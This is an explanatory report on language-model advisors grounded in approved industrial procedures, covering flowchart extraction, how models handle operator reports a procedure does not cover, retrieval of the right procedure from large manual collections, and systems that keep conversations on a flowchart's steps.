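# Language models grounded in industrial procedures, and what they do when an operator reports something the procedure does not cover

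## What a procedure-grounded advisor is

A procedure-grounded advisor is a program that helps an operator run or repair a machine or plant by recommending steps only from an approved written procedure. The operator types or speaks an observation, and the advisor replies with the next thing to check or do. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, interprets the observation and words the reply. Grounding means tying the model's answers to a given document so that anyone can trace each answer back to it.

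### Flowcharts, operating procedures and manuals

*Revitalising procedures*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines procedures as "agreed safe ways of doing things". Most are step-by-step instructions, but the term also covers checklists, diagrams and flowcharts, on paper or on a screen. How much detail a procedure needs depends on how much harm an error could do, how complex and how rare the task is, and how experienced the worker is. HSE treats manuals separately, as reference sets of full procedures that are good for training and as a record but usually too bulky to take to the job. A language model makes their bulk less of a problem, provided the system finds the right page.

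Diagnostic procedures are usually drawn as flowcharts. *Procedural Knowledge Extraction from Industrial Troubleshooting Guides Using Vision Language Models* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and Emmanouilidis, 2026) studies twelve Dutch-language guides from one manufacturer. Each is one to three pages long and contains roughly 30 to 100 conditions, decisions and actions. Diamonds contain questions, rectangles contain observations or actions, and arrows marked "ja" or "nee" (yes or no) lead away from each diamond. *FlowExtract* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) uses 35 diagrams of the same kind from a plant that makes household electronics. These follow ISO 5807, the international standard for flowchart symbols, which also has a rounded box for a start or end point, a box with a wavy lower edge for a reference to another document, and a circle for a jump to another page.

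Many plants keep these charts as scans or static PDFs, which must be converted into data before software can follow the arrows. FlowExtract does this by detecting the shapes, reading the text, and tracing each line backwards from its arrowhead. On seven test diagrams it found 99.2% of the boxes but only 54.6% of the arrows, and 85.5% of the arrows it proposed were correct. On the twelve guides, two small models from 2024 that take images as well as text did far worse. With a plain prompt, the better one recovered 27 of 536 links. Larger and newer models may do much better. Lost arrows matter to an advisor because, in the resulting data, a missing arrow can't be told apart from a branch that nobody wrote. The FlowExtract team intend a human expert to fill in the missing arrows.

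### Who writes them, and who signs them off

OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the American workplace safety rule for plants that hold dangerous quantities of certain chemicals, requires employers to write operating procedures. These must cover every phase from initial startup to emergency shutdown, and give the operating limits, the consequences of going outside them and the steps for getting back within them. Employees must have ready access to the procedures, and the employer must certify each year that they are current and accurate. The rule also requires written procedures for maintaining equipment such as pressure vessels, relief valves and pumps.

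Drug makers have a further layer of approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Written procedures; deviations* (2019) requires the appropriate departments to draft, review and approve procedures and any changes to them, and the quality control unit must then review and approve them too. The rule for medical gases, eCFR's *Written procedures; deviations*, uses almost the same words. In aviation, the manufacturer has most of the authority. eCFR's *Performance rules (general)* requires mechanics to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual or others that the regulator accepts. Makers of machinery sold in the European Union must also supply instructions, and from January 2027 they may do so digitally if users can download, save and print the file throughout the machine's life (Heuer-James and Schmeling, 2023, *New Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*).

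HSE's *Operating procedures* calls for plant management to name a competent person responsible for producing the procedures, validate each one before issue (preferably by walking through it at the equipment), and put every later change through a formal process. Its companion guide recommends that the people who use a procedure help write it. These users often keep private "black books" of notes and short cuts, some based on years of experience, and they tend not to read a procedure that ignores what those notes contain.

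All of this checking addresses whether the written steps are right much more than whether they are complete. OSHA's yearly certificate confirms that procedures are current and accurate. HSE acknowledges that nobody can write a procedure for every eventuality, and that a plant must ultimately rely on a competent workforce. Its other guide asks for start-up and shut-down procedures that take account of all eventualities, which is hard to reconcile with that position and less realistic.

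### Why a plant wants advice confined to the document

A language model can talk fluently about conveyors, pumps and bearings without being given a procedure, but its recommendations then come from training text that nobody at the plant has reviewed. The approved procedure has been through the drafting, validation and sign-off described above, so a recommendation taken from it carries the plant's authority. If the job goes wrong, an investigator can find the line of the procedure the advice came from and check whether it was at fault.

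The other worry is hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the word broadly covers "plausible yet nonfactual content", such as an invented torque setting stated as confidently as a real one. For an advisor with a source document, the definition must also include output that the source contradicts or does not support. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, cover both cases by defining hallucination as inaccurate modelling of a world, in a form the user can observe. They ask anyone who measures hallucination to state which world serves as the reference, which is awkward to do for a grounded advisor.

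When a language model controls robots or other hardware in a factory, a falsehood it states confidently can turn into physical action. *Large Language Model hallucination mitigation in three industrial use cases* (2026), from the Finnish research centre VTT, warns of this danger and adds that hallucinations wear down operators' trust in the system.

*DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 50 industrial flowcharts. The model is grounded by putting a whole flowchart into its instructions as structured data, with a rule that every suggestion must correspond to a step in it. The paper's reasoning is that a flowchart lists every admissible sequence of steps, so tying each reply to that list guards against invention. This works as intended against invented steps, but it was not designed to check whether a real step suits the case at hand.

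### The procedure as a graph

To say exactly when a step suits the case, it helps to write the flowchart down as a graph, in the mathematical sense of points joined by arrows. Take an invented example, much smaller than a real one. A conveyor belt drifts sideways, and the plant has this procedure for it:

| Node | Text | Permitted moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N1 | Is belt tension in the marked range? | yes → N2; no → N3 |
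| N2 | Is material built up on the tail roller? | yes → N4; no → N5 |
| N3 | Adjust the tensioner | done → N6 |
| N4 | Isolate the drive and clean the roller | done → N6 |
| N5 | Re-align the tail pulley | done → N6 |
| N6 | Return to service | none |

A procedure graph *G* = (*V*, *E*) consists of a set of nodes *V*, which are the steps, and a set of edges *E*, which are the permitted moves from one step to another. The example has six nodes, N1 to N6, and seven edges. Each edge *e* has a label ℓ(*e*), the observation that allows the move. The edge from N1 to N3 is labeled "no", short for "belt tension is not in the marked range". The labels on all the edges that leave a node *v* form *L*(*v*), the complete list of things an operator can report at that node and get an answer to. At N1 the list has two entries. N6 is a terminal node, which means that no edge leaves it, and an advisor that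 reaches it should stop giving steps.

The conversation also has a position in the graph, called the current node. When the operator has just been asked the tension question, the conversation is at N1, regardless of what may be true further down the chart.

*FloCA* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same definition for a system that guides users through flowcharts. One of its charts, on car electrics, has a node for checking whether the fuse wire has blown. If the user reports that it has, the edge with that condition leads to a check for a short circuit. Real industrial graphs are bigger but of the same kind. Those in DiagFlowBench have 7 to 60 nodes, 31 on average, and each decision has two to four outgoing edges.

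### When the report matches nothing

Operators seldom repeat a label word for word. At N1 someone might say "needle's well below the green band", and the advisor should take that as a "no". A report entails a label if a reasonable reader of the report would conclude that the label is true. Gil de Avalle and colleagues apply this test in DiagFlowBench, and they count paraphrases, synonyms and clear implications. An on-procedure input is a report that entails the label on at least one edge out of the current node, and the node that edge leads to is the correct next step. An off-procedure input is a report that entails none of those labels.

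Now suppose the operator, still at N1, says that the tail roller bearing is squealing. This is a real symptom, and quite possibly an urgent one, but it gives no information about belt tension. The report is off-procedure because it entails neither "yes" nor "no".

DiagFlowBench defines the right answer using the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter described for databases in 1978. People read a railway timetable this way. If it doesn't list a 14:10 to Leeds, they assume there isn't one. Applied to a procedure, the assumption means that when an operator reports something the procedure doesn't list, none of its steps is the correct response. The procedure doesn't list the squeal, so none of N1 to N6 is correct, and the advisor should not look for an answer among them.

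The assumption is about the document, not the machine. An experienced fitter would know a sensible response to a squealing bearing, but the procedure for a drifting belt does not contain it.

An advisor can reply to the squeal in three ways.

The advisor can recommend replacing the bearing. This is fabrication, which means recommending a step that is not in the procedure. The advice may well be sound, since a squealing bearing is often close to failure, but it is still fabrication because the step did not come from the procedure and nobody approved it for this job.

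The advisor can tell the operator to isolate the drive and clean the roller, which is node N4, an approved step in the procedure that includes the right safety precaution. But the operator reported no built-up material, and nobody has answered the tension question. Gil de Avalle and colleagues use the term "forced mapping" for recommending a real step of the procedure that the operator's report gave no reason to choose. If the operator follows this advice, the line stops, someone cleans a roller that may already have been clean, and the bearing goes back into service unchanged.

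The advisor can also reply that the procedure does not cover a squealing bearing and refer the operator to the maintenance lead. This is called abstention. An advisor abstains when it names no step and instead says the report is not covered, asks for clarification or refers the matter to a person. Of the three replies, fabrication, force-mapping and abstention, only abstention is correct for an off-procedure input. The ten models in DiagFlowBench seldom fabricated, but they force-mapped much more often.

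A check that looks up each recommended step in the procedure tests only whether the step is there, not whether it fits the situation. It therefore stops the advice to replace the bearing, which may fit but is not in the procedure. It passes the advice to clean the roller because the procedure includes that step, even though it does not fit.

Whether forced mapping counts as hallucination depends on the reference world, which Liu and colleagues want stated. "Clean the roller" contains nothing false if the reference world is only the text of the procedure, but if it also includes the current node and the operator's report, the recommendation falsely implies that the report called for cleaning. The DiagFlowBench paper places forced mapping outside the common classifications of hallucination but later describes it as the models' primary hallucination mode. The broader reference world is more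 useful for a plant, because the operator acts on the recommendation as an answer to the report.

The definitions don't fully fit real speech in at least two places. The operator at N1 might report muck caked on the tail roller. No edge out of N1 has that label, so the report is off-procedure there, but the edge from N2 to N4 does have it. An advisor that jumps to "clean the roller" has skipped the tension check, but the report did give it a reason to choose N4. Read literally, the paper's definitions make this reply neither fabrication nor forced mapping, though the paper treats the two as covering every failure to abstain.

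Mixed reports are probably the more common difficulty. In one of the paper's sample turns, a node asks whether a part is correctly placed on its insert, the fixture that holds it. The operator answers that the part is positioned right but the insert has a crack which the procedure does not mention. The paper classifies this answer as off-procedure, but the first half seems to be a plain "yes" under the paper's own entailment test. An advisor that just took the "yes" branch would follow the graph correctly but send the operator on with a cracked fixture. A good reply would probably record the answer and also refer the crack to someone, but none of the three categories covers a reply that does both.

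## Finding the right procedure in a collection of manuals

The advisor already had the right chart for the drifting conveyor, but in a real plant it usually has to find the chart first. Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, worked with the shipbuilder Fincantieri, whose naval system comes with over 100 manuals, each containing hundreds of procedures. Operators there have to pick the right manual, then look for the procedure with a document editor's search function. Aircraft mechanics have a similar problem. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, cite an estimate that mechanics spend 20 to 40% of their time looking things up. One job on the Airbus A320's anti-skid system needs 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents.

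Unlike a single flowchart, manuals on this scale generally don't fit into a model's instructions, so most systems search the collection first and give the model only what the search returns. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

### From a question to a handful of passages

The Fincantieri system has the standard design, in which software first cuts the manuals into passages, or chunks. Rossi and colleagues tried chunks of 400, 800 and 1,000 characters. The shortest chunks hold about 65 words, fewer than many procedures do. Some systems let neighbouring chunks overlap, so that a sentence near a cut appears in both.

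An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the system ranks the stored chunks by how closely their direction matches that of the question. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector **q** and a passage vector **p**, it is

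cos(**q**, **p**) = (**q** · **p**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖)

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of both vectors, so only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, if a question's vector is (2, 1), a passage at (4, 2) scores 1, although its vector is twice as long, and a passage at (1, 2) scores 0.8.

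Finally, the system puts the top few passages into the prompt ahead of the question, and the language model writes its answer from them. The prompt leaves out lower-ranked passages, even relevant ones. Rossi and colleagues gave the model four passages, and Ha and colleagues gave it five whole pages.

### Similar is not the same as applicable

Cosine similarity roughly measures whether two texts are about the same thing. But an operator needs a passage that covers this machine in its present state, comes from the current revision and recommends something the operator hasn't already done. The formula has no separate term for any of these requirements, and a model number in the text shifts the vector only a little, as every other word does.

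Two entries in the Fincantieri manuals describe, in exactly the same words, a pump whose vibration readings have disappeared from the control console. In one, the cause is a loose or damaged signal cable, which the operator should check; in the other, it is the accelerometer, the sensor that measures the vibration, which the operator should replace. The operator doesn't yet know the cause, so can't tell which entry applies. *SOPRAG* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a report of overheating, which may call for quite different procedures depending on the cause. It adds that cutting a manual into chunks can separate a step from the heading that names its equipment, making the step look relevant to machines it was not meant for.

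In a harder case from Bosch, a welding station keeps producing scrap, and the technician says that replacing the electrodes has not helped. According to *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a keyword search is liable to return documents on electrode maintenance, which the technician has already tried. Bosch's experts would next check for an offset in the welding position, then check the cylinder that corrects it, and then the grippers. An embedding search could easily make the same mistake, because a complaint that new electrodes made no difference is close in topic to instructions for replacing them. This last point is an inference, and *SuSi-RAG* offers the case as motivation without counting how often it happens.

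Revisions cause the same kind of trouble. *VersionRAG* (2025) uses the term "version conflation" for a search that returns near-identical text from the wrong version of a document. In its example, a question about one function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a software platform, returns passages from three versions, with conflicting information on whether the function is stable, experimental or being phased out. This evidence comes from software, but the same confusion seems likely with machine manuals, which also go through revisions.

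### Operators' words and the manual's words

Operators also use different terms from the manuals. Streloke, Rank and colleagues (2025), in *Shopfloor Terminology for RAG*, interviewed experienced German operators of a machine that makes wire harnesses. The operators call the manual's *Kabelwechsler* (cable changer) the *Magazin*, the guide tubes "small tubes", and the straightening unit the "rolling section".

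The team wrote 35 questions in two versions, one using the manual's terms and one using the operators', and ran both through the same pipeline with each of four embedding models. The language model had to answer from the retrieved passages or reply that it did not know. One expert marked the answers. On average, 67% were correct with the manual's terms and 11% with the operators'. The choice of embedding model also mattered, and all four gave consistent results on only 29% of the questions.

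The gap is probably narrower in daily use, because the team says it deliberately packed the questions with jargon. The meaning of the 67% is also not quite clear, since the abstract describes the better questions as expanded with curated synonyms, while the method section describes them as written in the manual's own terms. If the second description is right, 67% is close to the best a glossary could achieve with these models, because a glossary has to translate the operator's word first and will sometimes get it wrong.

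Part names and figure numbers can also be ambiguous in aviation manuals. Ha and colleagues note that manufacturers may call the same part a "washer" or a "spacer", and that the manual for the Cessna 172, a light aircraft, has a "figure 201" in every chapter. In *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG*, Ha and Islam (2026) describe a single engine whose manual and parts catalogue use different names for their figures.

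### What the search finds on a ship and in an aircraft manual

Rossi and colleagues drew 25 sets of symptoms at random from the Fincantieri manuals and wrote four questions about each. Each question used either the manual's terms or more generic synonyms, and either named the document containing the answer or did not. They tested three small open models: Llama (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Qwen (7 billion). The team designed the system to run entirely on a company's own computers, which protects confidential material, but ran these tests on a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. They collected 135,000 answers by repeating runs, changing settings and removing parts of the collection.

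When the question used the manual's terms, the search included the right passage among the four it retrieved 41% of the time and ranked it first 34% of the time. When the question used synonyms, those figures fell to 19% and 10%. The search never found the right passage for five of the 25 symptoms, and with synonyms that number rose to seven. A better embedding model might improve these results, but a stronger language model would not, because the search is over before the language model starts.

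The team then read through Qwen's answers by hand and counted an answer as wrong if it had nothing to do with the right procedure:

| Question | All steps | Some steps | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual's terms, document named | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| Synonyms, document named | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Manual's terms, no document named | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Synonyms, no document named | 24% | 20% | 56% |

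Some of the complete answers also contained extra steps that did not belong. The hand count fell steeply as the questions got vaguer, while scores from a panel of three other language models did not fall much. The hand count deserves more weight. In a trial on 33 questions, the panel's combined scores had a correlation of 0.69 with human scores.

Across the two groups that used the manual's terms, an average of 78% of answers were at least partly right, though the search had found the right passage only 41% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the settings, since the team hand-checked only the best configuration. Rossi and colleagues credit the language model's ability to adapt a similar procedure when the right one is missing. Some answers must also have come from general knowledge, because Qwen gave every step for 28% of the best-phrased questions even with nothing in the collection.

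An advisor's answer can be correct even if its steps didn't come from the passage shown beside it. This is a problem when the advisor should be traceable, because an operator who checks the source will find a different procedure.

The team also removed the troubleshooting actions from the collection but kept the symptoms. With the actions gone, between 52% and 72% of the answers were wrong, depending on the phrasing. In most of the errors, the model reused the wrong procedure, merged several into one, or gave generic advice. Rossi and colleagues see promise in the remaining answers, because an operator in an emergency may welcome a sensible guess. In a plant that allows only approved steps, even a good guess is a failure, because nobody approved that procedure for that fault. It is a separate question whether a model can detect that the passages it was given are insufficient and decline to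 answer.

The team firmly advises that the system always show its sources with each answer and clearly mark which content it retrieved and which it inferred. They also say operators should use their own skill to judge whether a procedure fits before carrying it out. They suggest training operators in the manual's vocabulary, which would help but puts the burden on operators who are already dealing with a broken machine.

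The VTT study *Large Language Model hallucination mitigation in three industrial use cases* uses three industrial projects to show how a system's architecture can include established safeguards against hallucination. It also describes a move from an online model to an offline one, and an appendix gives responses to a single query from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI hosts, and Qwen2.5-32B, which a company can run itself. The projects support the claim that engineers can build such safeguards into industrial systems, but finding out how many errors the safeguards prevent would require a measurement like Fincantieri's.

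Ha and colleagues got much better search results from the 961-page Cessna 172 manual. Their system embeds a picture of each page instead of cutting up the text, so diagrams and tables stay searchable. It then matches each word of the question to the part of the page it most resembles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 400 test questions from the manual, and two researchers and two certified mechanics reviewed them. The right page ranked first 69% of the time and was in the top five 93% of the time. For questions about diagrams, those figures fell to 47% and 84%. The results were probably better than Fincantieri's partly because the search covered only one manual and because questions written from a manual tend to share its vocabulary.

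When asked how to remove a VHF antenna, the system retrieved five pages, including a diagram on the page just after the correct one, but missed the correct page itself. Without it, GPT-4.1 fabricated a procedure from the drawings. Its version starts with disconnecting the cable, which is the manual's last step, and leaves out the first, turning the MASTER switch off.

In another case the system found the page where the section on an avionics unit begins but missed a caution three pages later. Three of its other results matched only because they name the unit. Ha and Islam's search of an engine manual similarly returned part of the procedure for removing a cylinder but not its continuation. They ran only eight queries, too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows how an operator could receive a genuine procedure that stops too early.

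### Searching by structure

Two systems from 2026 try to get closer to applicability by using the structure of the documents. In SOPRAG, Lin and colleagues keep each procedure whole and give it a "Procedure Card" with its title and a one-line summary. The search picks the cards closest to the question and then scores those candidates using three graphs that a language model extracted beforehand. The entity graph links procedures to equipment, parameters and alarm codes. The causal graph runs from symptoms through causes to procedures, and the flow graph holds the steps and conditions, much like the procedure graph of the conveyor. For a question *Q* and a procedure *S*, the total score is

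*R*(*Q*, *S*) = λ · Sim(*Q*, card) + (1 − λ) · (*w*<sub>E</sub>*R*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>C</sub>*R*<sub>C</sub> + *w*<sub>F</sub>*R*<sub>F</sub>)

Here λ sets how much the card counts, and *R*<sub>E</sub>, *R*<sub>C</sub> and *R*<sub>F</sub> are the scores from the entity, causal and flow graphs. A language model sets the weights of the three graphs for each question. For example, it gives the entity graph more weight for an alarm code and the causal graph more weight for a "why" question. The answering model then receives the steps of the highest-scoring procedure in order.

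Much of this still relies on similarity. *R*<sub>F</sub> is the highest similarity between the question and any single step of the procedure, so a technician who says that new electrodes didn't help would presumably raise the score of a procedure that recommends them.

Lin and colleagues tested SOPRAG on 1,000 questions written by a language model, over 800 documents. SOPRAG ranked the right procedure first for 40% of the questions on data centres and 46% of those on liquid cooling, compared with 30% and 38% for ordinary embeddings. The two methods tied at 63% for building management, and ordinary embeddings did better for airline services, 67% to 64%. In all four fields, SOPRAG placed the right procedure in its top five more often than ordinary embeddings did. SOPRAG's use of structure seems to help most in the harder collections, which here were the two drawn from real industrial sites.

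The scores for SOPRAG's written answers need more caution. GPT-4o graded them on whether they gave steps and were precise, concise and clear. SOPRAG scored a perfect 1.00 on the data-centre collection, where its first choice of procedure was wrong for six questions in ten. If the answers followed the top-ranked procedure, as the design specifies, most of those perfect marks went to instructions from the wrong document, though some near-duplicates may have served just as well. A grader that rewards clear steps can't be relied on to detect a wrong procedure.

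Bosch's SuSi-RAG searches records of past maintenance events. A language model splits the technician's question into fields, and the system compares them with the same fields in each record. It scores text fields by cosine similarity, and codes as 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Experts chose the weights: 0.40 for the symptom, 0.15 each for the component and error code, and 0.10 each for the station, process and production line. The system rescales the weights when a record has blank fields. It also lowers the total score when the question covers few of the record's fields, multiplying by 1 / (1 + 1/*m* − 1/*n*), where *n* is the number of fields in the record and *m* is the number of those that are also filled in from the question.

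In an invented example, a question gives a symptom and a component. Record A concerns the right component and its symptom has a similarity of 0.55, so it scores 0.40 × 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.37. Record B concerns a different component, but its symptom has a similarity of 0.95, so it scores 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. Both take the same discount of 0.75, so B stays ahead. A record about the wrong component misses out on the 0.15 but can still rank first. That may be deliberate, since the answer to one of Bosch's sample questions uses settings from a similar station.

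SuSi-RAG then combines this ranking with two others, one based on shared words and one from a model that processes the question and the record together. It ranked the right record first for 25 of 26 questions from Bosch experts, compared with 16 for a vector search with its own re-ranking and 18 for SuSi-RAG without its re-ranking stage. The vector search already had the right record in its top three for 24 of the questions, so most of the improvement came from ordering the records better. A domain expert's ratings of the answers rose from 44.9% to 84.1% of the maximum on 23 questions.

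None of the six weighted fields records what the technician has already tried. The words "even after replacing the electrodes" would affect the answer only if the symptom description included them or the model that writes the answer took them into account. Zhang and colleagues report no separate result for questions of this kind, so it is uncertain how far the system solves the problem that motivated it.

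The search results so far are below. The collections and questions differ too much for a ranking of the systems.

| Study | What the system searched | Right text first | Right text in the top few |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rossi and colleagues, manual's terms | Naval manuals | 34% | 41% (top four) |
| Rossi and colleagues, synonyms | Naval manuals | 10% | 19% (top four) |
| Ha and colleagues | One aircraft manual | 69% | 93% (top five) |
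| Lin and colleagues | Four sets of 53 to 414 documents | 40–64% | 64–93% (top five) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bosch maintenance records | 96% | 100% (top three) |

SuSi-RAG has also run on a Bosch production line for eight months and given 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529, and experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong, or 3.75% of all answers. Nobody checked the unflagged answers, so the true error rate is at least that high. A dashboard lists questions for which the system found no relevant past event, including 72 for one station. The plant's IT team uses the list to decide which records to correct or add.

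### A genuine procedure for the wrong fault

Suppose the plant with the drifting conveyor also has a procedure for a belt that slips on its drive pulley, and both procedures begin with belt tension. The operator reports that the belt is wandering and losing speed, and the search returns the chart for slipping. The operator answers the tension question, the answer matches a label, and the advisor moves to the next step. Every step from here on is documented, approved and reached by a permitted move, even though the search chose the wrong chart.

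This is forced mapping to a whole procedure instead of a single step. Checking that each step exists in the procedure won't catch the error, because every step does. Declining to answer also helps less than it did with a single chart. If the operator mentions something that the slipping chart doesn't list, an advisor is right to abstain on that chart, but another chart may have the answer, so it needs to search the collection again before telling the operator that the plant has no procedure.

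The studies measure only parts of this failure. The wrong procedure ranked first for 36 to 60% of Lin and colleagues' questions, and for 10 of the 26 Bosch questions under the older search. Rossi and colleagues list reusing the wrong procedure among the main errors when the right one is missing, but they don't count it separately from merged procedures and generic advice. None of the studies followed an operator through a wrong chart to the end, so how often that happens in a working plant is unknown. The Bosch error rate doesn't show this either, because operators are least likely to flag an answer that looks like a proper procedure.

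A language model that reads several candidate procedures can sometimes correct a search error, and better ranking clearly helps. Neither is enough for the two Fincantieri entries with identical symptoms, because the system needs more information from the operator to choose between them. In the Fincantieri tests, each question got a single reply, which could at best give both procedures and suggest checking the cable before replacing the accelerometer.

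## Keeping a conversation on the steps of a flowchart

Even with the right flowchart, the advisor must follow it until the job is done. At every turn, it must identify which node the conversation has reached and whether the operator's last message answers that node's question. An error in either task sends the operator to the wrong step.

### Charts turned into dialogues

In *End-to-End Learning of Flowchart Grounded Task-Oriented Dialogs*, Raghu, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) turned 12 troubleshooting flowcharts for cars and laptops into FloDial, a dataset of 2,738 dialogues. They began with 100 real conversations between customers and a human support agent. About 57% of the utterances followed a flowchart, and another 15% drew on knowledge outside it. FloDial includes both kinds of utterance, along with problem descriptions and closing remarks, but leaves out small talk and requests to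 hold.

The team took each path from a chart's first node to a solution and wrote several outlines of a conversation along it. At each node, a coin toss determined whether the user answered immediately or whether the user first asked how to do the check or the agent split the question into easier ones. Each opening complaint also included one answer from the path, so that an attentive agent could skip ahead. Crowd workers paraphrased every line, and a researcher corrected mistakes. For example, one worker had changed "Do you have an open circuit?" into a question about a closed circuit, which swaps the meanings of yes and no.

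Every outline follows a path through the flowchart, so every answer fits one of the chart's branches. Users ask side questions, but no outline includes a turn in which someone reports a symptom that isn't on the chart.

The team trained a model called FloNet on these dialogues. Its task was to produce the agent's next line from the conversation so far, the chart and a list of frequently asked questions (FAQs). The training data didn't tell it which node each line came from. FloNet has a retriever, which finds the most relevant node or FAQ entry, and a generator, the small language model GPT-2, which writes the reply from it. The probability of a reply *y* after a conversation *h* is

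*p*(*y* | *h*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *p*(*z* | *h*) · *p*(*y* | *h*, *z*)

where *z* runs over the nodes and FAQ entries. The first factor comes from the retriever and the second from the generator, and training adjusts both to make the agent's real line as probable as possible. To find a node, the retriever compares the conversation with the questions and answers that lead to that node from the top of the chart. In training it passes on its five best matches, and in use only the best one.

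The formula doesn't limit *z* to the neighbours of the current node, and FloNet doesn't store a current node. It works out its place in the chart afresh at every turn, so it can make a jump that no arrow permits. Raghu and colleagues found that it could handle charts that weren't in its training data.

### Where to keep the graph

Today's models can take in a whole flowchart at once, so a developer no longer has to retrieve it in pieces. One option is to list the chart's nodes and edges as text in the prompt, as DiagFlowBench does. The model then has every step available, but it must infer from the conversation which step it is on and which steps can come next. Another option is to show the model a picture of the chart, which avoids converting it to text but also requires the model to trace the arrows correctly.

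The remaining option is to keep the graph in an ordinary program outside the model. The program stores the current node and makes the moves, and the model handles only the language. Zou and colleagues built FloCA this way. Its program offers the model four functions, shown here with what they return for the conveyor procedure from the start of the report:

| Function | What it returns | Conveyor example |
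| --- | --- | --- |
| NodeAttr(node) | The text of the node | N1: "Is belt tension in the marked range?" |
| OutEdgeAttr(node) | The labels on the edges that leave it | N1: "yes", "no" |
| NextHop(node, label) | The node that edge leads to | N1 and "no": N3 |
| TerminalCheck(node) | 1 for a terminal node, otherwise 0 | N1: 0 |

The model compares the user's message with the labels from OutEdgeAttr rather than choosing a node directly. If the message supports one of the labels, the program moves along that edge. If it supports none, the program stays at the current node and the model explains the question or step further. If the user asks something the flowchart doesn't cover, such as how to test for a short circuit, FloCA searches a separate FAQ collection for an answer and stays at the current node until the user returns to the original question.

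Suppose the conveyor operator opens with "the belt's drifting again". FloCA starts at N1. The message supports neither label, so FloCA outputs a question about the tension. The operator says the needle is well below the green band. The model matches this to "no", the program moves to N3, and the model phrases the instruction to adjust the tensioner. If the operator asks which way to turn it, FloCA looks up the answer and stays at N3. When the operator reports that the job is done, NextHop returns N6, TerminalCheck returns 1, and the procedure ends.

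FloCA can also move past several nodes based on the operator's opening message. If the operator begins with "belt's drifting, tension's fine", FloCA passes through N1 without asking and starts with the question about material on the tail roller.

The program also prevents a jump from N1 to N4 when the operator in the earlier conveyor example reports muck caked on the tail roller, because no edge joins the two steps. The advisor has to settle the tension question first. It will then probably ask about the muck again at N2, because the prompt Zou and colleagues published for matching replies contains only the current question and the latest message.

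The design handles a report of a squealing bearing less well. According to the general description, FloCA should stay at N1 and ask about tension again. That avoids a wrong step, and it counts as abstention if the reply really asks for clarification, but nothing in the design makes the advisor tell the operator that the chart doesn't cover the squeal. The FloDial prompt has no option for staying and clarifying. The model can answer only "yes", "no" or "trigger", and "trigger" covers both new questions and changes of topic. A report of a squeal would presumably start an FAQ search, and the operator would get whatever entry came closest.

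### What happened over whole conversations

Earlier work mostly scored these systems by how closely each reply resembled the one in the dataset, which is a poor measure of whether a conversation reaches the right outcome. Zou and colleagues instead ran whole conversations, with another language model, DeepSeek-R1, playing the user in 484 FloDial test cases. It worked from facts that GPT-5 had extracted from the original dialogues. Each conversation could last at most twice as many turns as the original.

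In the table below, "right end" means the conversation reached the correct final node. "Right path" means it visited every correct node in the correct order, though it may have visited others too. The last column covers only the 134 cases in which the user's opening message should have let the advisor start partway down the chart.

| How the system gets the chart | Right end | Right path | Right start partway down |
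| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved parts (SA-FloNet) | 1.65% | 0.20% | 41.79% |
| Image, GPT-5 | 50.10% | 29.39% | 73.13% |
| Text in the prompt, GPT-5 | 87.16% | 79.29% | 67.91% |
| External program (FloCA), GPT-5 | 91.92% | 90.88% | 24.62% |

SA-FloNet, FloNet's 2022 successor, is much older than GPT-5, so comparing its row with the GPT-5 rows doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The three GPT-5 rows make a fairer comparison. Moving the graph from the prompt to a program raised the score for reaching the right end by about 5 points and the score for following the right path by almost 12.

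The second gain matters more to a plant. With the graph in the prompt, at least 7.9% of conversations reached the right end without passing through all the correct steps, compared with about 1% for FloCA. Claude Opus 4.1 gave an extreme example when Zou and colleagues added retrieval to the text version. It reached the right end in 87.16% of conversations and covered the right path in 6.62%. Someone who judged it by the final recommendation alone would hardly notice that it had skipped steps. (For GPT-5, adding retrieval left every published figure unchanged to two decimal places, which is odd enough to suggest a copying error.)

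Weaker models gained far more. With the graph in its prompt, Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open model, reached the right end in 0.20% of conversations and ran out of turns in 86%. With FloCA, it reached the right end in 83.85%. GPT-4o rose from 78.26% to 91.71%, almost level with GPT-5. Newer models may keep track of the current step better with the graph in the prompt, which would shrink FloCA's advantage.

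FloCA did much worse at starting partway down the chart. Because it moves forward only when the message clearly supports a label, it often starts too high on the chart and asks questions the user has in effect answered. In Zou and colleagues' example of an overheating laptop, the original user sent four messages and FloCA's user sent eight. The paper's measure of wasted turns doesn't capture this because it counts only turns on which the conversation stays at the same node. The delay would annoy an operator with a stopped line, but it is safer than starting too far down. In the laptop example, FloCA first asked whether the user could smell burning or see smoke, which the original conversation had skipped.

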